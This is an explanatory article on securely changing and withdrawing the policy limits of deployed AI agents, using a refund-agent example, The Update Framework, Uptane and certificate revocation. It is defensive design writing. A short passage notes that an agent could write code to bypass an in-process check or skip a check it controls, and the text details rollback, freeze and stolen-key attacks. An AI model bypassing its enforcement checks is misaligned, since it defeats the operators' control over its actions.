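# Securely updating and revoking the constraints on a deployed AI agent

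## What governs a deployed agent, and how changing it can go wrong

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task described in ordinary language through a series of actions. A language model decides the actions, their order and their number during the run. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) defines the term this way and points out that two runs of the same task can take different routes. An agent may query a database, send an e-mail, run code or pay out money, so its actions have effects outside the conversation. Ordinary software, called the harness, connects the model to its instructions and tools and executes the calls that the model proposes.

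Organisations must be able to tighten, loosen, restore or withdraw the limits on what their agents may do while those agents are running. They might discover a fraud, for example, or find that a rule blocks honest customers. Attackers can target the channel that delivers these changes, either to rewrite the rules instead of having to trick the model, or to block a new rule so they can keep operating under the old one.

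For example, a retailer runs 20 copies of a refund agent. Each copy reads complaints, looks up orders and makes one refund a minute. The agent's policy is the set of constraints it runs under, written in a form that software can apply. The current policy, version 7, allows refunds up to $500. After a fraud, the retailer writes version 8, which lowers the cap to $50.

### Where the cap could sit

The retailer can put its refund cap in four places. These places differ in how easily the retailer can change the cap and in what happens when the model proposes a $400 refund that exceeds it.

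It could train the model to refuse large refunds. Training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, and leaves no line of text to edit. Lowering the cap from $500 to $50 would mean producing new weights and replacing the model on all 20 copies, or asking the vendor to do so, which makes training an impractical way to set a refund cap. The weights do hold broad dispositions, such as a reluctance to help with fraud, and these change only when the model does.

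Writing the cap into the agent's instructions is much easier, since changing it only requires editing one sentence. But according to Kaptein and colleagues, prompting makes violations less likely and does not prevent them, because no mechanism stops the action once the model proposes it. Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, describes instruction files as "context, not enforced configuration" and warns that Claude may choose arbitrarily between two contradictory instructions. If the new $50 instruction arrives while the old $500 one is still in the context, the model has no reliable way to choose between them.

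Settings and permission policies work differently, because software applies them. The enforcement point, a component outside the model, checks each proposed action against the policy and allows or blocks it. If the cap is $50, it blocks a proposal for $400, however the model interpreted its instructions. This holds only if the check really is outside the model and every action passes through it. Kaptein and colleagues note that an agent able to write code could in principle write code that bypasses a check inside its own process, and that an agent can skip a check if it decides when to call it. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) recommends placing each limit as close as possible to the effect it limits. For the retailer, that means a payment service that itself rejects anything over $50, however the request reaches it.

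Enforcement can prevent unwanted actions only to the extent that the policy can express what the organisation wants. OpenAI gives the example of an invoice agent that notices a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The vendor and amount are within the rules, but renewing means signing a contract, which nobody had asked the agent to do. A spending threshold would not catch this, so OpenAI wants the agent's authority tied to its task, with separate approval for new commitments.

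The cap could also be written into a token, a signed and usually short-lived credential that lets its holder perform certain actions. In the arrangement OpenAI describes, the agent's software starts with a token for the whole task and exchanges it for narrower credentials, each valid for one resource. Software checks tokens too, so their limits are binding, but those limits are set when the token is issued. A token the retailer issued under version 7 keeps permitting $500 until it expires, unless the payment service also checks the current policy or the retailer revokes the token. Revoking a rule, key, token or permission means withdrawing it before it would have expired.

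Limits can also be lost when a system turns a policy into a credential. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes a user who allows an agent to send one summary to Alice. The written policy records this correctly, but the system then issues a credential for sending mail in general. The mail service accepts that credential as valid, so it would also deliver the summary to Bob.

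### From the author to the signature

Version 8 begins when someone in the fraud department changes 500 to 50. Suppose she types 5,000 instead. The change comes from the right employee through the right channel, so all 20 copies will accept it. Cryptography can't catch this mistake because the change is genuine. The retailer has to catch it by reviewing and testing the change before release, or by watching the first copies that receive it.

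Review takes time, though, and the old policy stays in force meanwhile. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) describes this happening to a deployed agent that checked the identity of applicants for a consumer credit product. The compliance team had dropped an extra verification step for applicants above a certain credit score. An automated feed delivered the new document, but the person who had to sign it off had not yet done so, and the agent kept retrieving the previous version and putting applicants through a check that was no longer required. Internal audit found the problem, which the monitoring had missed. The paper calls it the most consequential failure of the deployment, even though no attacker was involved.

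Once the retailer has approved version 8, its release system signs it. A digital signature uses a pair of keys, and the signer keeps one secret and publishes the other. The signing software computes a short fingerprint of the file, called a hash, and combines it with the secret key to produce a signature that travels with the file. Anyone with the public key can then check that the signature matches exactly this file and was made with the secret key. If even one digit of the cap changes, the check fails. According to the *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), signatures can be used to detect unauthorised changes, authenticate the signer, and give third parties evidence of who signed.

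This prevents simple forgery, because someone on the network who writes his own version 8 with a cap of $5,000 cannot produce a matching signature. But the protection depends entirely on the secret key. After a key compromise, in which an attacker gains use of that key, he can sign any policy he likes, and the copies have no way to distinguish it from the retailer's. The Update Framework's *Security* page, written for software updates, describes preparing for this by replacing keys quickly, placing little trust in any key on a networked machine, and requiring a threshold of several signatures, so that one stolen key is not enough. The signature scheme itself may also need replacing. On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, though not in NIST's newer post-quantum standards. A retailer whose copies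 accept only one signature scheme would have trouble moving to another.

### An old policy with a valid signature

Nothing on NIST's list concerns whether a document is still in force. The retailer's signature on version 7 still passes the check after version 8 comes out, because neither the file nor the key has changed. That result is correct, since the retailer did write version 7.

A date in the file is only limited evidence that the file is current. NIST (2009) observed that a signing time inside a signed message gives no assurance that the message was signed then unless there is reason to trust the clock. Even an accurate date, such as one showing that the retailer signed version 7 in March, cannot show that the retailer has signed nothing since.

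This gap allows two attacks. In a rollback attack, the attacker sends the old version 7 file to a copy that already runs version 8. If the copy checks only the signature, it installs the file and the cap is $500 again. In a freeze attack, the attacker controls a server or part of the network between the retailer and the copy, and never passes version 8 on. The copy keeps checking for updates and receiving version 7, with no sign that anything is wrong.

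Each copy can defend against rollback by remembering the highest version number it has accepted and refusing anything lower. If the retailer later wants the $500 cap back, it must issue it as version 9. This works only if the record survives. A technician who restores a machine from last week's backup may accidentally erase the record and bring back version 7 at the same time. A thief with the signing key can also exploit this defence by signing a version 1,000,000, after which the copies reject the retailer's real version 9 as out of date.

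Comparing version numbers does not protect against a freeze, because the frozen copy has never received version 8. It can still detect that it has received nothing recent from the retailer. The Update Framework therefore treats freshness as a requirement separate from integrity, and recommends that trust expire unless someone renews it. For instance, the retailer could sign a short statement every hour naming the latest version. A copy without a recent statement could then detect that it might be missing something, though not what.

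### The enforcement point and the money

Version 8 is now on the copy's disk, but it has no effect until the enforcement point loads it. An enforcement point that reads its policy only at start-up will keep applying the $500 cap until someone restarts it. Approvals can also outlast the policy they were made under. For example, the software may have approved a $400 refund under version 7 a minute ago and be about to send it. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) addresses this by attaching version values to each approval. When the action is about to take effect, the enforcement point compares these values with the current ones and refuses the action if any required value is stale or can't be verified. The $400 refund would then need a new decision under version 8, which would deny it.

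Past that point, the retailer gradually loses control. OpenAI separates stopping an agent from revoking its authority, because ending a task may leave a token valid in another service, while revoking a credential does not halt work already under way. According to Zhou and Zhang, how much a revocation achieves depends on how far the action has progressed. Revocation can block a read that has not happened yet. It can stop a request the agent has already submitted only if the service carrying it out cooperates, and it cannot recall information that has reached its recipient. Every action of this kind has a commit point, after which the system that asked for it can no longer stop it. If each of the 20 copies has one refund past its commit point when version 8 takes effect, the retailer could pay out up to $10,000 under the old cap, $9,000 more than the new cap would have allowed.

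The outcome of a payment request is uncertain if the connection breaks before the agent receives the payment service's response. Revoking the agent's permission then prevents a second attempt but doesn't show whether the first succeeded. Zhou and Zhang propose that the system record the request as possibly completed until the service confirms whether it was.

### When a copy cannot find out

If a copy requests the current policy and gets no answer, it can fail open and continue running, or fail closed and stop. MITRE's *CWE-636*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, describes failing open as, when an error occurs, falling back to a state less secure than the available alternatives. It attributes this to a wish to "fail functional" and keep administration and support costs down.

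If all 20 copies fail closed, 1,200 customers an hour go without their refunds, perhaps because of a broken cable. Failing closed also lets anyone who can cut the connection shut down the refund desk. But if the copies fail open, an attacker can carry out the freeze attack just by blocking the traffic, which keeps the $500 cap in force.

When a copy of the agent loses contact, a tolerable compromise for a refund cap is to let it pay up to $50 on its own and send anything larger to a person. This works because a lower cap is plainly safer. In the deployment that Guda and colleagues describe, credit applicants were harmed by a policy that was too strict, so falling back on the stricter rule would have prolonged the harm. They propose treating the arrival of a new, unapproved version as a warning that the current one may soon be replaced, and sending the affected cases to human reviewers until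 someone signs the new version.

### What one stale copy is worth

For the refund agent, we can calculate the most an attacker could gain from this by assuming he fills every refund slot with false claims at the cap.

| State of the 20 copies | Most he can take per minute | Per hour |
|---|---|---|
| All on version 8 | $1,000 | $60,000 |
| One on version 7, the rest on version 8 | $1,450 | $87,000 |
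| All on version 7 | $10,000 | $600,000 |

One copy on version 7 can pay out as much as ten on version 8. A dashboard would show the update as 95 per cent complete, but the maximum loss would be 45 per cent higher than the retailer intended. The attacker can exploit this without interfering with the other 19 copies, by resubmitting a $500 claim until it reaches the one that will pay it.

Each minute that one copy spends on version 7 exposes a further $450, whether the copy never left that version or was rolled back to it. A ten-minute rollback is therefore worth up to $4,500. Unintended delays add exposure at the same rate. If version 8 takes an hour to reach the fleet and all 20 copies stay on version 7 until then, the extra exposure is $540,000, which is what an attacker would get from holding a single copy back for 20 hours.

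## The Update Framework and Uptane

Software distributors had to deal with outdated files with valid signatures long before anyone deployed AI agents. A Linux user installs and updates programs through a package manager, which downloads them from a server called a repository. Most Linux distributions let outside organisations run mirrors, which are public copies of that repository. A mirror's operator has no signing key, so he can't alter a signed package without detection, but he chooses which signed files each client (a computer requesting updates) receives.

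### What a dishonest mirror could do

In *A Look In the Mirror*, Cappos, Samuel and colleagues (2008) examined what an attacker in that position could do to the users of ten package managers. They also tested how hard it was to become an official mirror by inventing a hosting company with a website and an administrator, leasing a server for $200 a month, and offering mirrors to Ubuntu, Debian, Fedora, CentOS and openSUSE. All five accepted, and the clients that then connected included military and government computers.

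The researchers logged these clients' requests and worked out which attacks would have succeeded, without attacking any of them. Three of the ten package managers used no signatures, so a mirror's operator could have given their users any program. The other seven used signatures, but six of them were open to rollback attacks, which the paper calls replay attacks. All ten were open to freeze attacks. *Attacks on Package Managers*, by the same researchers, gives the example of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. A mirror can keep a client on an insecure version of it by sending an old signed file list.

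An attacker's options depended on what the signature covered. The package managers YUM and urpmi checked signatures on packages but not on the list describing them. An attacker could rewrite the list so that every program appeared to require an old package with a known vulnerability, and the client would install both. If the distribution signed the whole list, the attacker could only present the repository as it was on an earlier day.

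To estimate the damage, the researchers took 13 days of requests to their CentOS mirror and assumed that the attacker could exploit 25 outdated package versions, picked at random. Signatures on the package descriptions cut the number of compromised clients to about 900, a quarter of the figure for the weakest package managers. Signing the whole catalogue cut it to under 500. They estimated that a mirror costing $50 a week could compromise 150 to 1,500 clients a week. For the better-protected package managers, these figures are upper bounds, because a rollback worked only on clients installing a package for the first time, and the researchers could not tell from the log which clients those were.

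Some of the distributions' precautions failed in ways that an operator of agents could easily repeat. Debian and Ubuntu served security fixes from a repository of their own, but this precaution failed open: when the repository was down, the package manager skipped it and relied on the mirrors. Several distributions sent an automatic probe to check that mirrors were up to date. Cappos and colleagues expected that an attacker could recognise the probe's address and send it current files while sending old ones to victims. An attacker could fool a retailer in the same way if the retailer tests its policy server only from head office.

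The researchers gave Stork, their own package manager, a signed catalogue with an expiry date, which added 2 to 5 per cent overhead. Samuel and Cappos (2009) reported in *package managers still vulnerable* that most major package managers had begun to fix the flaws, but that some of the most popular still did not fully protect their users.

### Four roles with separate keys

A signed catalogue is only as safe as the key that signs it. In August 2008 an intruder broke into the server on which Fedora signed its packages. Fedora then sent its users a new key in a package signed with the old one, even though the intruder might have had the old key. Around the same time, an intruder got Red Hat's system to sign malicious versions of OpenSSH, a remote-login program. Special hardware had probably kept the intruder from copying the key, but that made little difference because clients had no secure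 way to stop trusting the signed files. *Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems* (Samuel, Mathewson and colleagues, 2010) recounts both cases and treats being able to get any file signed as equivalent to having the key.

Their answer was The Update Framework, or TUF. It starts from the observation that the risk from a key is the chance of its theft multiplied by the damage a thief could do with it. A key that signs something every hour has to sit on a networked machine, where theft is more likely, so it should carry little authority. A key with great authority should stay offline and sign rarely. TUF therefore divides the work among four roles, each with its own keys and its own signed file. The retailer with the refund agents could set them up like this:

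| Role | What its signed file lists | Keys | File expires after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | The public keys and signature thresholds of all four roles | Three, offline; any two must sign | One year |
| Targets | The length and hash of each policy file | Three, offline; any two must sign | 30 days |
| Snapshot | The version number of the current targets file | One, on an internal server | One day |
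| Timestamp | The version number and hash of the current snapshot file | One, on a networked server | One hour |

The 2010 paper calls the snapshot role the release role. The role stops an attacker from combining files that were never current at the same time, such as a new refund policy and last year's list of approved suppliers.

Root and targets use threshold signatures, so a change counts only when a set number of separate key holders have signed it. A thief with one of the retailer's three targets keys cannot sign anything the copies would accept. If he has a 5 per cent chance of stealing any given key in a year, and the thefts are independent, his chance of stealing at least two is 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³, or about 0.7 per cent. Independence is the weak assumption, because Samuel and colleagues expect a small organisation with many keys to store several of them together, and keys stored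 together protect it no better than a single key would. They recommend separate machines, different passwords and keys generated by different software, in case one program produces weak keys.

A signature threshold also delays emergency changes. If the second signer takes half an hour to answer the phone, all 20 copies keep the $500 cap for that half hour, which adds $270,000 of exposure.

### The client's checks, in order

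Each copy of the refund agent needs a trust anchor, a key or certificate that it trusts from the start. In TUF this is a root file, which the retailer installs along with the copy. TUF doesn't protect that first installation.

Suppose the current timestamp file is number 900, and that it leads through snapshot 7 and targets 7 to policy version 7. To release version 8, two of the three signers sign targets file 8, which contains the new policy's hash. The retailer's servers then sign snapshot 8 and timestamp 901. When a copy next looks for updates, it follows the procedure in the specification of The Update Framework:

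1. It looks for a root file newer than its own and verifies each one it finds, in sequence. It then checks that the last of them has not expired. This tells it which keys to trust for everything else.
2. It downloads the timestamp file and checks the signature, then the version number, which must be higher than that of the timestamp it has stored. The snapshot number inside must not have fallen. The expiry date must lie in the future.
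3. It downloads the snapshot file and checks that the hash and version match the timestamp's entry and that the signature is good. No file in the list may have gone back to a lower version or disappeared. The snapshot must not have expired.
4. It checks the targets file in the same way against the snapshot's entry, this time requiring two signatures.
5. It downloads the policy, stopping at the listed length, and compares the hash. Only then does the framework release the file to the enforcement point.

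An attacker who recorded all the version 7 files now tries to bring back the $500 cap. The signatures are all genuine, but the copy still rejects each old file. If he sends timestamp 900, the copy discards it and reports a possible rollback because it has already stored 901. If he lets timestamp 901 through and substitutes snapshot 7, its version and hash don't match those listed in timestamp 901. Targets 7 doesn't match snapshot 8, and the old policy file doesn't match the hash in targets 8.

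The defence relies on the stored numbers, and a newly started copy has none. Kuppusamy (2017) pointed out the equivalent gap for software, which is that a client can refuse anything older than what is on its disk but has no record for a program it has never installed. If the retailer starts a twenty-first copy, an attacker can feed it timestamp 900 and the complete set of version 7 files. These files will pass every check until timestamp 900 expires. The same applies to a copy that loses its disk at each restart. According to the documentation on Docs.rs for Tough, a TUF client written in Rust, the program needs a directory on a persistent file system to detect rollbacks.

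Programmers can also get these checks wrong. Cybersecurity Help's *Vulnerability identifier* describes a flaw in versions 0.1.0 to 0.2.0 of the TUF client written in Go. These versions did not check correctly for rollbacks in files other than the root file, so a remote attacker could force clients to install older software.

### How long a freeze can last

The expiry date also limits freeze attacks. In the worst case, the retailer signs timestamp 900 a moment before it releases version 8, and the attacker blocks everything afterwards. The copy can rely on timestamp 900 for 60 minutes and make at most 60 refunds in that time. At $500 each, they total $30,000, compared with $3,000 under the new cap. If the attacker freezes all 20 copies, the extra exposure is $540,000, the same as for an hour's delay in delivery.

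A five-minute expiry would cut that to $45,000. But any fault that kept the timestamp server from signing for more than five minutes would then stop the whole refund desk.

The 60-minute limit holds only if the copy stops, or falls back to a safe cap, when the timestamp expires. TUF doesn't require either. The specification leaves error handling to the surrounding application, and a client that finds an expired file abandons the update. This is sensible for a package manager, because a computer should keep running when its software catalogue is out of date. But a refund agent that abandons the update keeps paying $500, so in effect it fails open. The retailer has to program the enforcement point to stop or fall back to the safe cap.

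The order of the checks can also hide a freeze attack. Suppose the attacker keeps sending timestamp 900 to a copy that already has it. The specification requires the client to compare version numbers before expiry dates. If the numbers are equal, the client discards the download and ends the cycle before checking expiry. It reports no error, because equal numbers normally mean that nothing has changed. Elsewhere the specification forbids trusting an expired file, but a programmer who implemented only the numbered steps could miss the freeze. The safest arrangement for the retailer is a separate timer in the enforcement point that checks the stored timestamp's expiry before every refund.

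The copy's clock also has to be right. If it runs 40 minutes slow, the freeze can last up to 100 minutes. If the attacker can keep setting the clock back, the freeze can last indefinitely. Samuel and colleagues warned of this in 2010, and the specification still lists wrong clocks as an open question.

### What a thief can do with each key

Samuel and colleagues worked out which attacks each key theft makes possible. The table below gives their results with the current role names. The results apply to a thief who has enough keys to meet a role's threshold and can also answer clients' requests, for instance by running a mirror.

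| Stolen keys | Install a false policy | Prolong a freeze | Combine files from different dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timestamp | No | Until the snapshot, targets or root file expires | No |
| Snapshot | No | No | No |
| Targets | No | No | No |
| Timestamp and snapshot | No | Until the targets or root file expires | Yes |
| Timestamp and targets | No | Until the snapshot, targets or root file expires | No |
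| Snapshot and targets | No | No | No |
| Timestamp, snapshot and targets | Yes | Until the root file expires | Yes |
| Root | Yes | Yes | Yes |

When several files limit a freeze, it ends when the first of them expires. A thief with the timestamp key can keep signing new statements that version 7 is current until snapshot 7 expires, after at most a day. In that time, one copy of the agent makes 1,440 refunds, worth up to $648,000 more than version 8 permits. This is far worse than an ordinary one-hour freeze, and a good reason not to give the snapshot file a long life just because its key seems harmless.

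The separation in the table disappears if the keys are on the same machine. *PEP 458* (Kuppusamy, Diaz and colleagues, 2013) proposed TUF for the Python Package Index (PyPI), the public repository of Python software. Developers expect their uploads to be available at once, so PyPI has to sign them automatically. The proposal allows a single online key for the timestamp, the snapshot and the lists of individual packages, on the grounds that an intruder who could steal one online key could probably steal them all. It therefore treats these roles as one in its own table of attacks. An intruder who breaks in once can distribute malicious software until the files signed offline expire, which may take a year. Special hardware could stop the intruder from copying the key, but not from using it while he had access.

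A retailer that changes its refund policy twice a month doesn't have this problem and can keep the targets keys offline. A companion proposal, *PEP 480* (Kuppusamy, Diaz and colleagues, 2014), would bring PyPI closer to that position by having developers sign their own packages with keys that PyPI never holds.

### Recovering from a stolen key

Suppose a thief steals the retailer's timestamp key and signs a timestamp numbered 1,000,000, so that the copies reject the real timestamp, number 902. This is called a fast-forward attack.

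The holders of the root keys write root file 2, which lists a new timestamp key in place of the stolen one. A copy that trusts root file 1 accepts file 2 only if the new file's number is exactly one higher and it carries enough signatures to meet both the old file's threshold and its own. If root file 1 required two signatures and root file 2 requires three, the new file needs two from the old list of keys and three from the new list. Signatures from the old keys show that the change comes from people the copy already trusts, and signatures from the new keys show that the new holders have working keys, so the retailer doesn't lock itself out. Here only the timestamp key is changing, so the same two root holders can meet both thresholds.

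A copy that was switched off for a long time may be several root files behind. It downloads each missing file in turn and checks it against the one before. Under the specification, it checks the expiry date of only the last file. The retailer must therefore keep every old root file available for as long as some copy might need it.

Once a copy detects that the timestamp or snapshot keys have changed, it deletes its stored timestamp and snapshot files, including the number 1,000,000. It can then accept timestamp 902, signed with the new key. Deleting the old numbers doesn't allow a rollback, because the old timestamps were signed with a key that the copy no longer trusts. The reset also clears an inflated number for the targets file, since the client keeps that record in the stored snapshot. But TUF doesn't reset counters outside its own files. If the retailer's enforcement point separately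 stores the highest policy number it has received, the retailer needs another way to reset that.

The thief can delay the recovery by withholding root file 2, which requires no root key. Samuel and colleagues distinguish explicit revocation, in which someone must tell the client to stop trusting a key, from implicit revocation, in which trust expires. An attacker on the network can't stop trust from expiring, but he can block a revocation message, which is also a problem for web certificates. For the retailer, the deception ends when the snapshot reaches its one-day expiry, again provided that the enforcement point acts on it.

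If the thief takes one of the three root keys, the holders of the other two can sign a root file that removes the stolen key. If he takes two, he can sign a root file himself and appoint his own signers for every role. The retailer then has to deliver a new root file some other way, such as by reinstalling each copy. The specification advises assuming that the attacker has already installed malware and describes safe recovery as "nearly impossible".

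Replacing stolen keys doesn't remove what the thief signed with them. Under PEP 458, PyPI's administrators compare every listed file with the last snapshot known to be good, restore the files that differ, raise the version numbers and issue a new snapshot. This requires a trustworthy record of the good files, so Kuppusamy and colleagues suggest keeping isolated mirrors or storing the hash of every file on an offline device.

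The retailer could use the same procedure to change its signature scheme, because the root file names a scheme for each key. The specification documents three schemes, RSA, Ed25519 and ECDSA, which all predate the post-quantum standards, but it permits others. The retailer has to make the change while the old scheme is still secure. Once that scheme is broken, an attacker could forge the old signatures and write his own root file.

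### What Uptane adds for vehicles

A modern car contains dozens of small computers, called electronic control units, which run systems such as the brakes and the touchscreen. Two cars of the same model may need different software because they have different parts. TUF offers every client the same catalogue, and each client picks the right file. Uptane extends TUF for vehicles by adding a way to decide centrally which software each unit should install.

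Uptane uses two repositories. According to the project's demonstration guide on Ecosyste.ms, the image repository holds the software images and general information about them, while the director repository produces instructions for specific vehicles. A unit that performs the full set of checks installs an image only if signed metadata from both repositories lists it. The manufacturer can keep the image repository's most important keys offline, as in TUF, but the director needs its keys online because it has to respond to individual cars. A thief who steals the director's keys can assign a car the wrong image from those the manufacturer has approved, but can't add a new one. Units with too little computing power for the full checks verify only the director's targets file and rely on a stronger unit in the car to do the rest.

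The director also learns what each unit is running from signed reports the units send back. A sample report in a presentation by Gerasimov (2018) contains the unit's serial number, the name, length and hash of its installed image, and a field for any attacks it has detected. The car's main unit, called the primary, gathers the reports into a vehicle version manifest, which Uptane's standard describes as a master list of the images on all units. If a car keeps reporting an old image after the director has assigned it a new one, the manufacturer can suspect a fault or a freeze attack.

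The manufacturer needs keys to check these reports, and a thief could misuse those keys. If the units share secret keys with the manufacturer, Uptane's deployment guide recommends storing them on an isolated server that the director can use only to check the signature on a report or encrypt an image for a particular unit. Someone who breaks into the director then can't read the keys.

Uptane also adds a trusted source of time, since a unit without a reliable clock can't tell whether a file has expired. In the architecture that Visalom, Antoci and Andronescu describe, the primary communicates with a time server as well as the two repositories. A unit sends a random token, and the server returns the current time and the token under one signature. An attacker can't replay an old reply, because it contains a different token. An attacker could still stop the unit's clock by blocking replies, so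 the unit also needs a local timer that keeps counting from the last signed time.

### A fleet of agents with different policies

The retailer might be in a similar position to the carmaker. Suppose 15 of its copies serve the public, with a cap of $50, and five serve business customers, with a cap of $500. Both policies are current and correctly signed, so TUF's checks on signatures, versions and dates wouldn't stop a public copy from running the business policy. If the copy chooses its policy according to a local setting, an attacker could switch it to the business policy just by changing that setting.

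With Uptane's division, the policy signers would approve both policies offline, and an online director would sign a statement assigning one of them to each copy. A thief with the director's keys could assign the business policy to all 15 public copies, exposing an extra $6,750 a minute, but couldn't raise any cap to $5,000. The most generous policy still on the approved list limits the damage, so the retailer should remove policies from the list when it retires them.

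TUF can also divide authority among departments, because the targets role can delegate signing for certain file names to other keys. The fraud department could sign refund policies and the purchasing department could sign policies for buying agents, and neither could change the other's. In an early trial with PyPI, Samuel and colleagues gave each of more than 8,000 libraries its own delegated role. To withdraw a delegation, the targets role signs a new file that omits it.

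Signed reports would help the retailer find a single copy still on version 7. For an agent, the enforcement point itself should write the report, because a hash of the file on disk doesn't show which policy is loaded. The signing key has to be stored where the agent can't run code, or someone who has hijacked the agent could have it sign a false report. Each report should also contain a fresh token from the retailer, so that an attacker who rolls a copy back can't replay a report the copy sent before the rollback.

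TUF and Uptane protect files only until the right file reaches the right machine. Refunds already approved under version 7 need a separate check. Some designs use an epoch for this, which is a version counter that only increases.

### Adoption and limits

The Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which oversees widely used open-source infrastructure, lists TUF at its highest maturity level, "graduated", according to API Evangelist's *The Update Framework (TUF)*. Kuppusamy and colleagues cite TUF's use in Notary, which provides signing for Docker's software containers. The source code for Google's Fuchsia operating system includes a TUF client.

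PyPI has moved much more slowly, although some of TUF's designers wrote its proposal, PEP 458, which dates from September 2013. It was put on hold in early 2019 until the Python Software Foundation had found money for the work, and the Python community later accepted it. EuroPython's *It’s happening* (2024), the announcement of a conference talk, reported that PEP 458 had still not reached production after a decade and attributed this to the difficulty of fitting TUF into existing package managers. The talk presented the Repository Service for TUF (RSTUF), a tool meant to take over most of the work. De Araujo's *RSTUF v1.0.0 Release* (2025) announced the tool's first stable version in August 2025. PEP 480, the proposal for developers to sign their own packages, is still a draft.

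A retailer with 20 copies of an agent and a handful of policies would need only tiny signed lists. PyPI, by contrast, had more than two million files to list, and Kuppusamy and colleagues calculated that its signed lists would add 69 per cent to a new user's first download. The retailer's main work would be looking after the offline keys and making sure that someone can use them at short notice.

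No arrangement of keys protects users if the rightful keyholders sign something harmful. Samuel and colleagues set this problem aside by assuming that a project's internal processes are secure. When Python's developers discussed *PEP 458*, one participant pointed out that every malicious package then known on PyPI had arrived as a legitimate upload, and that the proposal would have stopped none of them. He worried that people would consider PyPI's security solved and stop investing in it.

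In March 2026 attackers compromised LiteLLM and Telnyx, two popular Python packages, through a weakness in how both projects used an outside security tool in their automated workflows. Under PEP 458, PyPI signs whatever arrives through a project's account, so its signatures would have covered the attackers' files too. PyPI responded with a non-cryptographic limit on uploads. According to *PyPI now rejects new files after 14 days*, it stopped accepting new files for releases more than two weeks old, which prevents an attacker with a stolen publishing token from adding malicious files to versions that people already trust.

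A threshold would catch the fraud department's mistyped $5,000 cap only if the second signer looked at the number.

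## Withdrawing trust in web certificates and Secure Boot

TUF determines which file a client accepts next. Withdrawing trust the client has already given is a different problem. Web browsers have this problem with certificates, and PCs have it with the software that starts the operating system.

When a browser opens an encrypted connection to a bank, the bank's server sends a certificate, a signed file that ties the bank's web address to a public key. An organisation called a certificate authority signs the certificate after checking that the applicant controls the address. The browser comes with root certificates from these authorities, and these roots are its trust anchors. It checks the bank's certificate by following the signatures back to one of the roots, usually through an intermediate certificate.

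A thief who steals a bank's secret key can impersonate the bank until the certificate for that key expires. The bank can get a new certificate for a new key within minutes, but the old one is still correctly signed and in date. The authority that issued the old certificate has to revoke it, and the revocation has to reach every browser.

### Lists, queries and stapled answers

The oldest method is the certificate revocation list, a signed file in which an authority lists the serial numbers of the certificates it has revoked. Mozilla's *CRLite* counts about 3,000 such lists totaling 300 megabytes, far too much for every browser to download each day.

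With the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), the browser checks one certificate at a time with the certificate authority. The authority returns a signed answer of "good", "revoked" or "unknown", which typically stays valid for a few days. These checks are slow, and they reveal to the authority which sites each visitor opens. ImperialViolet's *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (2012), a blog post by a Google Chrome developer, reported that successful checks took a median of about 300 milliseconds and a mean of nearly a second.

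Stapling avoids both problems because the bank's server fetches the signed answer itself and sends it with the certificate. But ImperialViolet's *No, don't enable revocation checking* (2014) points out that a thief who runs a false server can staple a "good" answer saved before the revocation and keep reusing it until it expires. Suppose the retailer's refund agents confirmed their policy with stapled answers valid for four days. A thief who saved one just before version 8 came out could keep one copy of the agent on version 7 for 5,760 minutes, which at $450 a minute exposes about $2.6 million.

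### When the check gets no answer

Browsers that used OCSP generally failed open, accepting certificates they could not check. Their developers call this soft-fail. Refusing those certificates would have caused practical problems. Hotel networks often block everything except their own login page, and that page may itself need a certificate check. Status servers also break down, and anyone able to overload an authority's status server could have taken many websites offline.

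The thief with the bank's old key can set up a false Wi-Fi hotspot and present the revoked certificate to a customer who connects. The browser queries the authority, but the thief carries all the customer's traffic and drops the query. After a short wait, the browser accepts the certificate. ImperialViolet compared soft-fail checks like this one to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash". The result is the same as in a freeze attack, but it can last longer than a freeze under TUF because it can continue until the certificate expires, which in 2014 could be years away.

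The argument depends on whether the attacker can interfere with the victim's connection to the authority. Someone who e-mails the victim a malicious program signed with a stolen key usually can't, so ImperialViolet considered online checks worthwhile for signed programs, even if they fail open.

Chrome replaced the OCSP query with a list of important revocations, which Google sends to every browser through the update mechanism. An attacker can block the list too, but has to start when the revocation goes out and continue until the attack. With OCSP, the attacker only had to block one query during the attack. However, Chrome's list leaves out most revocations. According to Mozilla, it recently held about 35,000 of four million, less than 1 per cent. Google had hoped that certificate authorities would separate urgent revocations from administrative ones, but about half of all revocations have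 no stated reason.

Firefox's local list has included all revoked certificates since 2025. Its system, CRLite, compresses the list into about 300 kilobytes of downloads a day. The browser updates its copy every 12 hours and checks it locally, so there is no query for an attacker to drop. An attacker can still try to block the updates, and a browser that keeps using an old list has failed open, but the attacker now needs to control the victim's connection for much longer.

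### DigiNotar

All these methods assume that the authority knows which certificates to revoke. DigiNotar, a Dutch authority that browsers trusted worldwide, did not know this after a break-in in 2011. The security company Fox-IT investigated the break-in, and *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012) reconstructs it. The intruder entered through DigiNotar's public web servers on 17 June, reached the servers that managed its certificates on 1 July and issued his first false certificate on 10 July.

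DigiNotar kept its signing keys in a hardware module inside a heavily secured room. As at Red Hat, the intruder could get signatures without copying a key, as long as the key was active while he controlled the server that sent requests to the module. Staff activated the keys with smartcards, but DigiNotar had no record of when. Some servers generated revocation lists automatically, according to their logs. Each list requires a signature, so those keys must have been active, which also made them available to the intruder.

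On 19 July DigiNotar staff repaired an automatic test that compared the certificates issued with the company's records, and it immediately reported a mismatch. DigiNotar revoked 128 certificates that day. According to the interim report *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach* (Prins, 2011), it revoked another 204 by 27 July. The company hired a security firm and concluded it had contained the intrusion. It did not tell Mozilla, even though some of the certificates were for Mozilla's add-ons site.

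DigiNotar had missed a false certificate that was valid for all of Google's subdomains and whose serial number appeared nowhere in the system's records. DigiNotar's status server answered "good" for any number not on its revocation list, as was normal under the protocol. Browsers that checked the certificate therefore received a signed response that it was good, so the attacker didn't have to block these checks.

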